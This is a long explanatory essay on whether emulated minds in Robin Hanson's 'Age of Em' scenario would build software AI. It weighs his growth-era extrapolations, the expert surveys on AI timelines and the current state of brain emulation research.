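# Would emulated minds build software AI and so begin another era?

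## What is an emulation era, and what could end it?

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, close enough to the original to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. Science fiction writers and futurists have discussed the idea for decades, mostly asking whether such a copy would be conscious or would still be the same person. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked what would happen to work, wages and growth if such copies became cheap. He answered in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which he revised and lengthened in 2018. "Em" is his word for an emulation.

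In the book, emulations take over nearly all the world's work within about a century, and the economy then grows so fast that the whole period may last only a calendar year or two. Hanson does not try to describe what comes next. Most of his critics have in mind the more familiar kind of AI, built by programming or training, but they disagree with him about how soon it would follow. Some say hours, while Hanson's estimate is closer to a year, which most emulations would experience as many centuries.

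### Copying a mind and building one

In the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, Hanson describes making an em by scanning a particular brain to record the features of its cells and the connections between them, then building a computer model that processes signals according to those features and connections. A good enough em gives roughly the same outputs for the same inputs as the original person, so one could talk with it and persuade it to do a job. The researcher Carl Shulman includes an economic requirement in his definition. In his *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, emulations are programs that can substitute for human labour in almost every niche and are cheap to copy. Neither definition mentions consciousness, and an emulation that felt nothing would still compete for jobs.

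Software AI is AI built by any method other than copying an individual's brain. Hanson calls it "usual AI" and means algorithms that people write, including statistical ones. Today's large trained networks also count, since they learn from data. The question here is about human-level software AI, meaning software that could replace human or emulated workers in nearly all jobs. A program that outperforms every human mathematician but cannot manage a warehouse or calm an angry customer does not meet that standard.

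In John Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explains why people might copy a brain before understanding how it thinks by comparing the task to moving a useful program from an old computer to a new one. A programmer could watch the old program, guess how it works, and write a new program that does the same things, which is like building software AI. Or the programmer could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. This requires understanding the old machine but not the program. In brain emulation, the brain is the old machine, and engineers would need models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and cheap computers. In 2016, Hanson thought none of the three was good enough yet, but he expected all of them to be ready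 within roughly a century.

The comparison shows that understanding is unnecessary in principle, but it makes the practical job look easier than it is. Engineers designed the old computer and wrote down what each of its instructions does, whereas no one has such a specification for the neuron. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's book, points out that neuroscientists still don't know how much small molecules or glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) matter to brain function. If a model leaves out something important, it will malfunction, and engineers who don't understand the whole will have trouble finding out why.

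If engineers can make an em without knowing how it thinks, then having ems does not by itself tell anyone how to write an artificial mind from scratch. Much of the dispute about what follows emulations depends on this point. Hanson assumes that brains are still poorly understood when ems arrive, so their makers can apply a limited set of useful adjustments but cannot reorganise an em's mind into something better. He also assumes that software AI is then less than halfway to human level. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) identifies the difficulty of understanding human-level intelligence as the book's most doubtful assumption. If intelligence turned out to be easy to understand, the reason for expecting a long gap between ems and software AI would largely disappear.

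### What the world of emulations would look like

Hanson's book covers everything from cooling pipes to swearing, and most of that has no bearing on what comes next. A few features do.

The first is copying. An employer trains one em for a job and then makes as many copies as there are positions, each with the same skills and memories up to the moment of copying. In Alexander's example, a company with a thousand openings for programmers finds one excellent, hard-working programmer and copies her a thousand times. With labour this easy to produce, competition drives wages down until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Hanson estimates that almost all wages end up within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and utilities an em needs. Most ems descend from the thousand or so humans best suited to the work. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living by working.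 Those who own anything live on investments that grow as fast as the em economy.

Ems can also run at different speeds. The *Introduction* gives a range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, with the typical em running about a thousand times faster. Over this range, the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed. The money that runs one em at a million times human speed for a day could instead run a thousand ems at a thousand times human speed for that day, and either would produce a million days of work. The advantage of the faster em is that it finishes sooner on tasks that one mind has to do in sequence.

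The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson expects the em economy to double roughly every month, perhaps faster, mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make other machines. More of this growth would come from a rising population of ems than from new ideas, so the economy could double without its technology advancing nearly as much. The estimate that the whole era would last a year or two rests partly on history. By Hanson's count, the economy has doubled seven to ten times in each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras, and an em economy would double that many times within about a year.

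### Two clocks

A claim that software AI would come "soon" after emulations is ambiguous until somebody says whose time it refers to. Objective time is time by the clock and calendar. Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it, and for an em it equals objective time multiplied by the em's speed. The conversion is simple arithmetic:

| Objective time | Experienced at 1,000 times human speed | Experienced at 1,000,000 times human speed |
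|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 hour | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 week | 19 years | 19,000 years |
| 1 month | 83 years | 83,000 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 1 million years |

In Hanson's scenario the economy doubles every month, which looks frenzied to a human. But a typical em experiences 83 years between doublings, as the one-month row shows. That is more than five times as long as a person waits for a doubling today, so the em's world seems rather stable to it. It can learn a trade and practise it for a lifetime without much retraining.

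Hanson uses these figures somewhat loosely. He says that a year or two would seem like "several millennia" to typical ems, but at exactly 1,000 times human speed it would seem like one or two millennia. Elsewhere he treats a doubling as a subjective century, which requires a speed of about 1,200. The difference is unimportant because the estimate of monthly doubling is so rough.

The choice of clock matters much more. If human-level software AI appeared two weeks after ems took over most work, humans would see one upheaval, with ems as a brief prelude to software AI. A typical em would have lived 38 years in between, long enough for a career. If the gap were three hours, the typical em would get about four months, but an em at a million times human speed would get more than three centuries. Such fast ems would be rare because of their cost. Retired ems, by contrast, save money by running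 slowly. One that runs at a thousandth of human speed experiences a calendar year as about nine hours and could miss most of the era in one long sleep.

Whether to measure the era in subjective or calendar time depends on the purpose. Subjective time determines whether em society can develop its own institutions and traditions, and how far research that consists mostly of thinking can progress. Calendar time matters more for building a chip factory, which takes as long as the machinery requires, however fast its planners think. Humans, who would want some warning before the world changes a second time, can only go by calendar time.

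### What might come next

Hanson told Horgan that the age of em begins when ems are cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs, and ends when the economy changes yet again. By that definition, the era ends only with another change of comparable size. Inventing human-level software AI would not be enough by itself, and people disagree about whether software AI would be such a change.

The shortest estimate comes from readers who find the book too tame. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that the objection he hears most from these readers, whom he does not name, is that even if ems come first, ordinary AI will appear "a few hours later", so the era is too short to be worth studying. Shulman came close to this view in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a November 2008 post on Overcoming Bias. The project that builds the first emulations would employ many skilled engineers.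 According to a summary from the *Rerunning the Sequences* series, once its emulations ran faster than humans, the project could emulate those engineers and start an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI improves itself at an accelerating pace. This differs from the "few hours" claim because the runaway improvement begins with the emulations and the software that runs them, and the summary gives no date for an artificial mind of some other design.

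Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that about ten economic doublings would probably separate the first ems from human-level software AI. If the economy doubled every month, that would take ten months, which a typical em would experience as something like ten centuries. He later added that the handover might have no clear date. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on the same blog, he argues that ems would displace humans quickly because an em is a close substitute for a human and has far better hardware. He expects software to displace ems only gradually, one kind of task after another, because both would by then run on the same machines and mental work is so varied that ems could stay competitive at many jobs for a long time.

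Some people who seem to reject this timetable accept it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, wrote in the comments under Alexander's review that software superintelligence "far superior to humans" would follow after two years of ems, which is longer than Hanson's ten months. He calls the scenario very incomplete because, in his view, the book stops just before the event that decides what happens to humanity. He and Hanson could therefore agree on every date and still disagree about whether the em era is worth a book, because Kokotajlo measures the era in calendar time and Hanson measures it in lifetimes.

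Something other than software AI could also end the era. Hanson commits to very little about what that might be. In Klein's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) he says only that after a year or two something else may happen, "I know not what". His book says a collapse or a big revolution could kill humans and the ems who have retired to slow speeds. Alexander lists an apocalypse, superintelligent AI and something too strange to predict as possible endings, and one of his worries suggests another. He fears that employers might give their ems the equivalent of permanent stimulant drugs, or control the parts of their minds that produce pleasure, until the ems could think only about the task in front of them. He sees almost no interesting difference between that world and one without human-like minds. If he is right, the age of em could end without anyone inventing a new intelligence.

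The remaining possibility is that the era never starts. Alexander expects software AI to arrive before emulations, in which case it wouldn't matter how long ems would take to build it. Hanson assumes the reverse, and holds that emulations would come first even if they took many centuries. But in *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to Alexander's review on Overcoming Bias, he claims less expertise on how likely cheap ems are to be the next huge social change than on what would happen if they were.

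Yet his confidence in the book has since gone up. In it he gave his analysis an unconditional chance of at least 5 percent of proving useful, and in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* he raised the figure to 80 percent. But the prediction had also become easier to satisfy. He no longer requires ems to do almost all the work, and now considers the scenario relevant even if they earn only 10 percent of the world's income soon after they appear. That could happen even if software already does most jobs when the first em is switched on. Emulations might still have a busy and interesting history in such a world, but humans would already have done most of the work of building software AI.

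## Do past growth eras suggest that another would follow?

The historical part of Hanson's case for a short em era comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper he began in 1998 and revised through 2000. He proposed that the human economy grew at a nearly steady rate for a very long time, jumped fairly quickly to a rate roughly a hundred times faster, and later jumped again. If ems brought a third jump, a fourth might soon follow.

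### Three eras and two jumps

The paper starts from the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world product, the total value of everything people produce, which go back to one million BC. For most of that time, De Long based his estimates on guesses about population, because people lived so close to subsistence that output rose and fell with their number. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with two newer population estimates, which extended the series to two million BC and gave him 54 data points.

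He then looked for a simple formula to match them, and modeled the economy as a sum of parts, each doubling at its own fixed pace. Farming doubles about every 900 years and foraging takes more than 200,000, so farming can start out tiny beside foraging and still overtake it. The whole economy then grows at farming's pace. A sum of four such parts fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. The best simple curve of continuous acceleration had an error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004.

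*The Age of Em* uses rounder numbers, with the economy doubling about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years today. At each change of era, the growth rate doubled six to eight times, so growth became 64 to 256 times faster.

The last two rows below apply that range, along with Hanson's seven to ten doublings per era, to the next change and the one after it. Hanson did not publish the resulting figures.

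| Era | Economy doubles every | Faster than the era before by | Time for seven to ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – | 1.8 to 2.5 million years |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times | 7,000 to 10,000 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 67 times | 105 to 150 years |
| Emulations | 3 to 12 weeks | 64 to 256 times | 5 months to 2.3 years |
| The era after | 2 to 32 hours | 64 to 256 times | 14 hours to 13 days |

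Hanson writes that the next economy might double every few weeks or months, and that after another ten doublings it could be ready for an era "that doubles in hours". The calculated doubling time for that later era is also in hours, except at the slow end, where it is a little over a day.

Ems and humans would experience the later jump very differently. To an em running at 1,000 times human speed, a doubling time of 2 to 32 hours would feel like 12 weeks to 3.7 years. At the fast end, the economy would seem to grow about as fast to the em as the em economy would to a human. Hanson expects the change from industry to ems to take about five years, a third of the present doubling time. If the next change took the same fraction of an em doubling time, humans would have one to four weeks of warning, which the typical em would experience as 20 to 80 years.

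The same method can be extended to a third step, which would give an economy that doubles in between 28 seconds and half an hour. After a few more steps, whole eras would last less than a second. Hanson agrees that physical limits must end the sequence, so the method has to fail at some point. Two past jumps are too few to tell whether it would fail before or after the em era.

### A later era with no named cause

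Hanson made this calculation by fitting curves to estimates of total output, without any assumptions about ems or software AI. He guesses on other grounds that ems will bring the next era, and he doesn't suggest what would bring the one after that.

He suggests a general explanation of why eras might follow one another. Societies grow by spreading innovations, he argues, and each faster way of spreading them becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density. Foragers needed reliable food before they could settle down and build up tools and trade. Farmers needed a fine enough division of labour before specialists could share ideas through networks such as scientific societies. In the paper he notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, long before the world economy grew nearly that fast. If he is right, an em economy might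 contain a small sector that doubled every few hours or days well before growth in the whole economy visibly changed. That sector could be software AI, but it could also be a new way of organising ems.

The LessWrong post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later restatement of Hanson's view. In it, he says that an economy dominated by AI is the most likely cause of the coming transition, perhaps in the form of emulations and perhaps in "more alien forms", and that another transition might plausibly follow within a year or two. Under that wording, software AI could start the first of the two eras, and the second would need some other cause. Human-level software AI also would not guarantee a jump in growth. If it took over from ems one task at a time, as Hanson expects, growth might speed up only gradually.

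So the historical pattern is no evidence that software AI would end the em era. At most it is evidence that something would.

### How much two jumps can support

The range of 64 to 256 comes from two jumps in the table, one 250-fold and one 67-fold. Hanson's forecast assumes that each new jump is a random draw from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If so, the next jump is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so it has only a one in three chance of falling between the earlier two. The chance that the next two jumps both fall there is one in six. Even on Hanson's assumption, then, "3 to 12 weeks" is a poor guide to how wrong the forecast might be.

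Hanson tries to find a third jump in biology. The brain size of the largest-brained animals doubled about every 34 million years over the past 550 million, and the change from that pace to the growth rate of the foraging era was a speed-up of just over seven doublings, strikingly close to the other two jumps. But Hanson concedes that brain size "isn't directly comparable" with economic output, and measuring a different feature of prehistoric life could have given a different ratio.

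The number of eras is also less settled than the table makes it look. Hanson's first fit needed four parts, including one with no obvious name that doubled every 58 years and became dominant in about 1730. In that fit, the industrial revolution was two smaller steps, one that sped up growth about 15-fold and one that sped it up less than 4-fold. If the next jump resembled the smaller step, the economy would double every four years and an em era would last for decades.

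To get back to three eras, Hanson changed how the parts combine. He replaced the simple sum of an old sector *x* and a new sector *y* with a standard economists' formula, (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is ordinary addition when *a* equals 1. A larger *a* makes the switch from old to new more abrupt, as happens when the two compete for the same land and workers, and an *a* near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit gave 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry, so farming displaced foraging, while industry grew alongside farming. The average error fell slightly, to 1.7 percent. In this version, which Hanson prefers, industry's true doubling time is 6.3 years, and the economy has not reached that pace because it is still partway through the change. In the next era, the economy would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

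The same history therefore gives him a next doubling time of nine days to four years, depending on the formula. His published forecast changed with the formula. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email of June 1998, he put the doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of the final paper, he put it at "days, not years", though he wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" this.

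Hanson tested both formulas by fitting them to data up to 1900 and using them to predict growth over the next century. World product grew 37-fold. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, while his preferred formula predicted 22-fold because it put the switch to industry forty years too late. He concluded that the method is worse at predicting timing than growth rates.

The preferred formula has fit the years since less well. Its published values imply that world product should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019 (again, simple arithmetic). *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that the doubling actually took 19 years. The formula predicted that growth would speed up towards a six-year doubling time, but growth slowed.

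Timing matters a great deal here because the length of the em era is a forecast. If the industrial era had contained only as many doublings as foraging or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996 by the preferred formula. Hanson gets 2067 or 2075 by counting the doublings another way. He also allows for an era of twenty doublings, more than any era so far has had. At the growth rates in the table, the em era would then last one to nearly five years instead of five months to 2.3 years.

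### Were there separate eras at all?

All of these fits depend on ancient figures that may be close to worthless. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) reports that the population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in a classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel was criticizing a rival to Hanson's theory, the claim that growth has sped up continuously with the size of the economy. But his objection also applies to Hanson's theory, because De Long took his population figures for those millennia from the same source as Kremer. Some of the figures may also be circular. A reader on Overcoming Bias asked whether the estimates of world product had been made independently of the exponential curves that Hanson later fitted to them.

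Garfinkel still finds distinct eras plausible, for reasons that don't depend on the numbers. Foragers could not accumulate much capital because they kept moving, and farming economies ran on plants and muscle with almost no organised research. He thinks it would be odd if one simple equation covered both them and a modern industrial economy. Among the alternatives to continuous acceleration, he thinks the most likely is that growth was irregular within each era, with only a rough ceiling on its speed, rather than steady as Hanson proposes. If so, there may have been real jumps between eras, but their sizes are unknown, and nobody can extrapolate from them to a doubling time in weeks.

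Roodman takes the opposite view of the eras. In his model the economy's growth rate is proportional to y^B, where *y* is the economy's size. Growth is steady if B is zero, but if B is greater than zero, a bigger economy grows faster, because more people have more ideas and everyone can use them. From data going back to 10,000 BC he estimates B at 0.55, so every doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so the next would take 13 years, then 9, then 6, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years. In his full model, which also includes random shocks, the median date for infinite output is 2047.

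Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used a similar equation to predict that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth had slowed to about 1 percent a year by the time Roodman wrote. He reads his result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. He also admits that his model doesn't easily fit the well-measured fact that output per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably even 1.7 percent a year since 1820.

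If Roodman is right, an em economy would keep speeding up, rather than doubling monthly for a long stretch and then jumping to a faster rate. Suppose its first doubling took a month and growth then accelerated at his estimated rate. Ten doublings would take about three months instead of ten. This is only an illustration, since nobody can measure B for an em economy, but it shows that without separate eras the em world would be shorter and have no clear boundary at its end.

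Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended continuous acceleration in the comments under Garfinkel's post. He argued that a model with three separate growth rates should fit better even if it is false, because it has more adjustable numbers, yet it fits badly after 1500, where the data are best. Garfinkel replied that a messy change spreading from country to country needn't look like the sum of two neat curves, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas had raised populations in those centuries for reasons that might never recur. Neither persuaded the other, but Christiano also offered a description of history that needs no eras. In it, growth speeds up at random moments, which tend to come sooner when the economy is already growing faster, so there is a real chance of acceleration during every doubling. If that chance were 10 percent, a made-up figure, an em economy would have about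 a 65 percent chance of speeding up again within ten doublings. Christiano's own summary of what history implies for the future is "maybe, maybe not".

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that another great speed-up could happen this century whether past growth came in distinct eras or accelerated continuously. He sees no very strong reason to expect eras to follow a regular pattern, but calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess about what happens if they do.

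Newer research questions the steady doubling within each era. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, tends to rise by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) describes the distant past as a series of straight lines, with the yearly increase changing from one line to the next. There would still be distinct periods, but growth within them would not be exponential. This weakens Hanson's picture of ems less than one might expect, because most of the growth in it comes from making more workers.

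### When to trust a trend

Some critics think that extrapolating from past growth eras is the wrong kind of reasoning. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a blogger who expects AI to be catastrophic asks how anyone can know when a trend applies. The blogger's example is whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill all humans. The bomb would hit the economy in minutes, far faster than any change of era in Hanson's table, but people would judge whether it would kill everyone by asking what such a blast does, and no one would count the trend as evidence. The blogger suspects that people always settle the question by causal reasoning first, and cite the trend afterwards if it agrees.

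In a comment under the post, Hanson (evidently) replied that the blogger calls his rates arbitrary but "you offer no other basis for estimating such rates". This is a good answer to someone who claims to know that AI will take over in days, but a weaker defence of the trend itself, since the lack of a better estimate doesn't make a poor one reliable. The blogger responded that computer science can constrain predictions about the future where history can't. On this view, programs that plan well enough to reshape the world are probably possible and probably simple, so the path to the first one need not be long, but this argument doesn't provide a rate either.

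The objection is stronger against the second of Hanson's two jumps. For the first, the jump to ems, he has a causal account as well as a trend: factories could produce workers as fast as other machines. One could therefore discard every figure from before 1900 and still expect something dramatic. For the jump after that, he has only the trend, which he extends one step further based on two earlier cases.

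Hanson defends such forecasts by arguing that they would have sounded just as fantastic before each of the previous jumps. A farmer in 1500 would have disbelieved a forecast that the economy would one day double every 15 years. That is a good reason not to dismiss a later era because it sounds absurd, but the farmer would have been right to reject most other claims that sounded absurd to him.

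## Would emulations arrive before software AI?

These forecasts matter only if emulations arrive before human-level software AI. Hanson's main evidence that they would comes from experienced AI researchers. Starting in 2012, he asked them how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the whole distance to human ability. Most answered 5 to 10 percent. At that pace the whole distance would take two to four centuries, while Hanson expected the technology for emulation in about a century.

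Hanson's own guess was the same. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for forecasting AI, quotes the blog post that began the exercise. In the areas he knew best, those involving probability, Hanson thought AI had come "about 5-10% of the distance", and he had noticed no acceleration.

This arithmetic roughly supports his further claim that software AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. A field that covers 5 percent of the distance every twenty years covers 25 percent in a century, which brings it to 30 percent when added to the 5 percent already covered. At 10 percent every twenty years, the same calculation gives 60 percent. The claim therefore holds if the pace is constant and below about 8 percent every twenty years.

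### Fifteen conversations

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers, which Hanson collected from about fifteen people between 2012 and 2017 when he met them socially. Melanie Mitchell gave 5 percent for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan gave 10 percent for knowledge representation. Thore Husfeldt gave less than half a percent for explanations that humans can understand, which implies more than 4,000 years. Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that meets a set of conditions, as in timetabling) had passed human level twenty years earlier.

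To turn such answers into a date, AI Impacts assumed that each subfield keeps its average pace and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. This gave an estimate of 372 years from 2020. A single answer in 2012 of 5 percent progress over the previous 20 years gives the same number, because that pace implies 400 years in total, of which 28 had passed by 2020.

Even Hanson's own evidence made the assumption of a constant pace doubtful. The introduction to the list mentions only one person who saw acceleration, but the list itself includes four, along with three who saw a steady pace and two who saw a slowdown. The others gave no answer, and Hanson may not have asked them.

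Language offers a partial test. In 2013 Claire Cardie said that language processing had come 20 percent of the way to human level in twenty years, a pace that would get it there in 2093. Three years later Henry Kautz said 10 percent, which implies 2196, although he also thought progress was speeding up. Peter Norvig, who agreed with Cardie, told Hanson in 2014 that the field still had far to go on deeper question answering. Chatbots now routinely answer difficult questions. Whatever distance remains, the field has since moved faster than the half a percent or one percent a year these estimates imply. But one subfield can't settle the matter, because software that replaces workers in nearly all jobs also needs progress in slower subfields, such as robotic grasping, where Aaron Dollar put twenty years of progress at under 1 percent.

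In 2016 AI Impacts similarly asked machine learning researchers how far their area had come since they began working in it. The 107 usable answers implied a median of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's sample. Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. When AI Impacts applied the same filter, the median rose to 142 years, but only eight people were left. Answers from respondents with less than ten years' experience implied 24 years.

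AI Impacts suggests two reasons why veterans seem more pessimistic. Most of the progress may have been recent, so that a veteran's average includes slow decades that a newcomer never saw, or newcomers may overrate the progress they have watched. The first explanation favours the shorter estimates if the recent pace continues, and 67 percent of the respondents thought their subfield was accelerating. Emulations could still come first on Hanson's schedule if software AI takes 142 years, but almost certainly not if it takes 36. His premise therefore depended on the judgment of about two dozen experienced people across both surveys, and on future progress matching the average pace over their careers.

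In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson accepts that researchers give shorter times when asked directly, usually 40 or 50 years, but doubts that anyone should believe them. Survey respondents gave times about twice as long for most people losing their jobs as for computers being able to do nearly everything. Yet if computers can do everything more cheaply, employers should use them. Hanson attributes the difference to people trusting simple theories and neglecting messy details when they think about a distant, abstract event.

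He also argued that innovation mostly consists of many small steps. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from 1800 on, and he thought AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was no more exceptional than earlier leaps in computing. Each AI boom had produced demonstrations that convinced people the goal was close. This is a sensible reason not to infer too much from one impressive program, but it doesn't justify assuming a constant pace, because small steps can come faster and faster.

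### Alexander's objections

In his 2016 review, Alexander complained that Hanson had set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers in favour of informal conversations. It bothered him more that Hanson had not consulted a single neuroscientist. Hanson's estimate of a century for emulation cited a few hopeful articles by futurists who didn't work on brains or scanners. Hanson was therefore comparing a pessimistic estimate for software AI, from people who knew its difficulties, with an optimistic estimate for emulation, from people who mostly did not.

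Alexander also expected AI research to speed up as the economy and its research budget grew, which Hanson doubts. Judging by past inventions, Alexander thought copying biology was the less promising route. Engineers built cars by working out combustion, without imitating the proteins in muscle, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings. AI programs were already beating chess grandmasters, he wrote, while people trying to emulate brains were "still struggling to make a worm that will wriggle".

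Hanson's reply to the review on Overcoming Bias is mostly about whether the lives of hard-working ems would have value, and it does not address these objections. But his 2019 interview suggests how he might answer the point about cars and aeroplanes. He thinks intelligence consists of a great many tools, each useful for a limited range of tasks, with no simple essence. An engine needed only one good principle to beat muscle at one job, but if a mind needs thousands of separate tools, copying a mind that already has them might be quicker than inventing them all.

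Modern AI makes this answer less persuasive. Hanson's comparison with old software includes only two options, copying a program or working out what it does and writing a new one. Training a neural network is a third. Engineers supply data and a measure of success, and training produces thousands of tricks that nobody designed and that the network's makers often can't explain. So even if Hanson is right that intelligence is a large collection of tools, people may be able to reproduce the collection without understanding it or copying a brain.

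Hanson has kept his long timeline all the same. *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated piece he contributed when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, gives 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. He is "pretty sure" it won't come within thirty years and offers to bet on it. In 1983 he left graduate school in physics because AI demonstrations had convinced him that machines would soon outthink people. After nine years in AI research, he concluded that similar demonstrations come along every decade. He would rather watch the share of world income that goes to AI, which was tiny and rising very slowly when he wrote.

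In the same piece he calls emulations only "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. That is close to even odds, and a much weaker claim than one would expect from a forecast of ems in one century and software AI in two to four. The date of 2150 also covers human-level AI of either kind, so the forecast for the first ems is later too. The book's forecast was within about a century of 2016.

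### Where software AI stands

Hanson noticed no acceleration in 2012, but researchers can now measure some. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on this index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. The best score was 142 in December 2024 and 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives 167 for OpenAI's newest flagship model.

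METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive measure, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, that was three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least sixteen hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its current tasks unsuitable for measuring anything longer.

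Neither number measures how much of the distance to human-level AI has been covered. Epoch's index doesn't identify a score at which software could replace the world's workers, and METR's tasks come mostly from programming and related work. Someone who accepts both numbers can still expect a long wait if they believe the last part of the distance is the hardest, but it is difficult for them to keep projecting progress at the average pace of 1992 to 2012.

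Forecasters have responded by moving their dates earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy institute RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2030s. The review defines AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at human level. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

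In the same survey, the median date for full automation of human labour was 2116. This is the inconsistency Hanson complained about, although the gap between the two dates had shrunk from about 104 years in the previous survey to 69. Part of the gap is reasonable, because full automation requires employers to adopt the machines as well as researchers to build them. But the later date better matches the definition of human-level software AI used here, and it leaves time for emulations to come first. Using 2047 as evidence against Hanson therefore requires a reason to trust the 2116 answer less, since both came from the same people. One reason is that the 2116 answer is less stable, having moved 48 years closer since the previous survey.

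More recent forecasts don't cover all jobs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), panelists forecast when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median date of 2047.

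Individual opinions can change much faster. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that it would take another decade to make AI agents really work. Two months later, after trying some new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Hanson would see this as the effect of a good demonstration, though Karpathy had been using these tools for his own work.

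### Where emulation stands

The best evidence on emulation comes from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes emulation from simulation. An emulation reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the processes that cause it, while a simulation only has to match the behaviour. A language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation in this sense. It may sound like the writer, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer.

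An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, which researchers make by slicing and imaging dead tissue. It also needs recordings of living neurons that show how each kind responds to its inputs, and a computer model that fits both the map and the recordings. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with figures from *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion essay by their co-author Schons.

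| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons, for a few minutes | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Several whole brains imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80 percent of the brain | Control of eye movements, swimming in response to moving scenes |
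| Fruit fly | 140,000 | A complete female brain and a complete male central nervous system | Tens of thousands of neurons | Responses involved in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the brain | Up to a million neurons, about 1 percent | Single regions, such as 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Very small samples, from patients | Every neuron in simplified form, with guessed wiring |

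The simulated worm now wriggles, which it could barely do when Alexander wrote. It still doesn't learn, although researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986. The fly model, which a group at Berkeley published in 2024, is impressive within narrow limits. When the researchers gave it a simulated taste of sugar, activity spread through the real wiring diagram in patterns that matched recordings from living flies reasonably well. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the simulated fly could not walk away, court a mate or remember the sugar.

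The human row looks more advanced than it is, because the simulation it describes tested computers more than it modeled any person's brain. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, covering about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real speed. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron several times fewer connections than a real one has.

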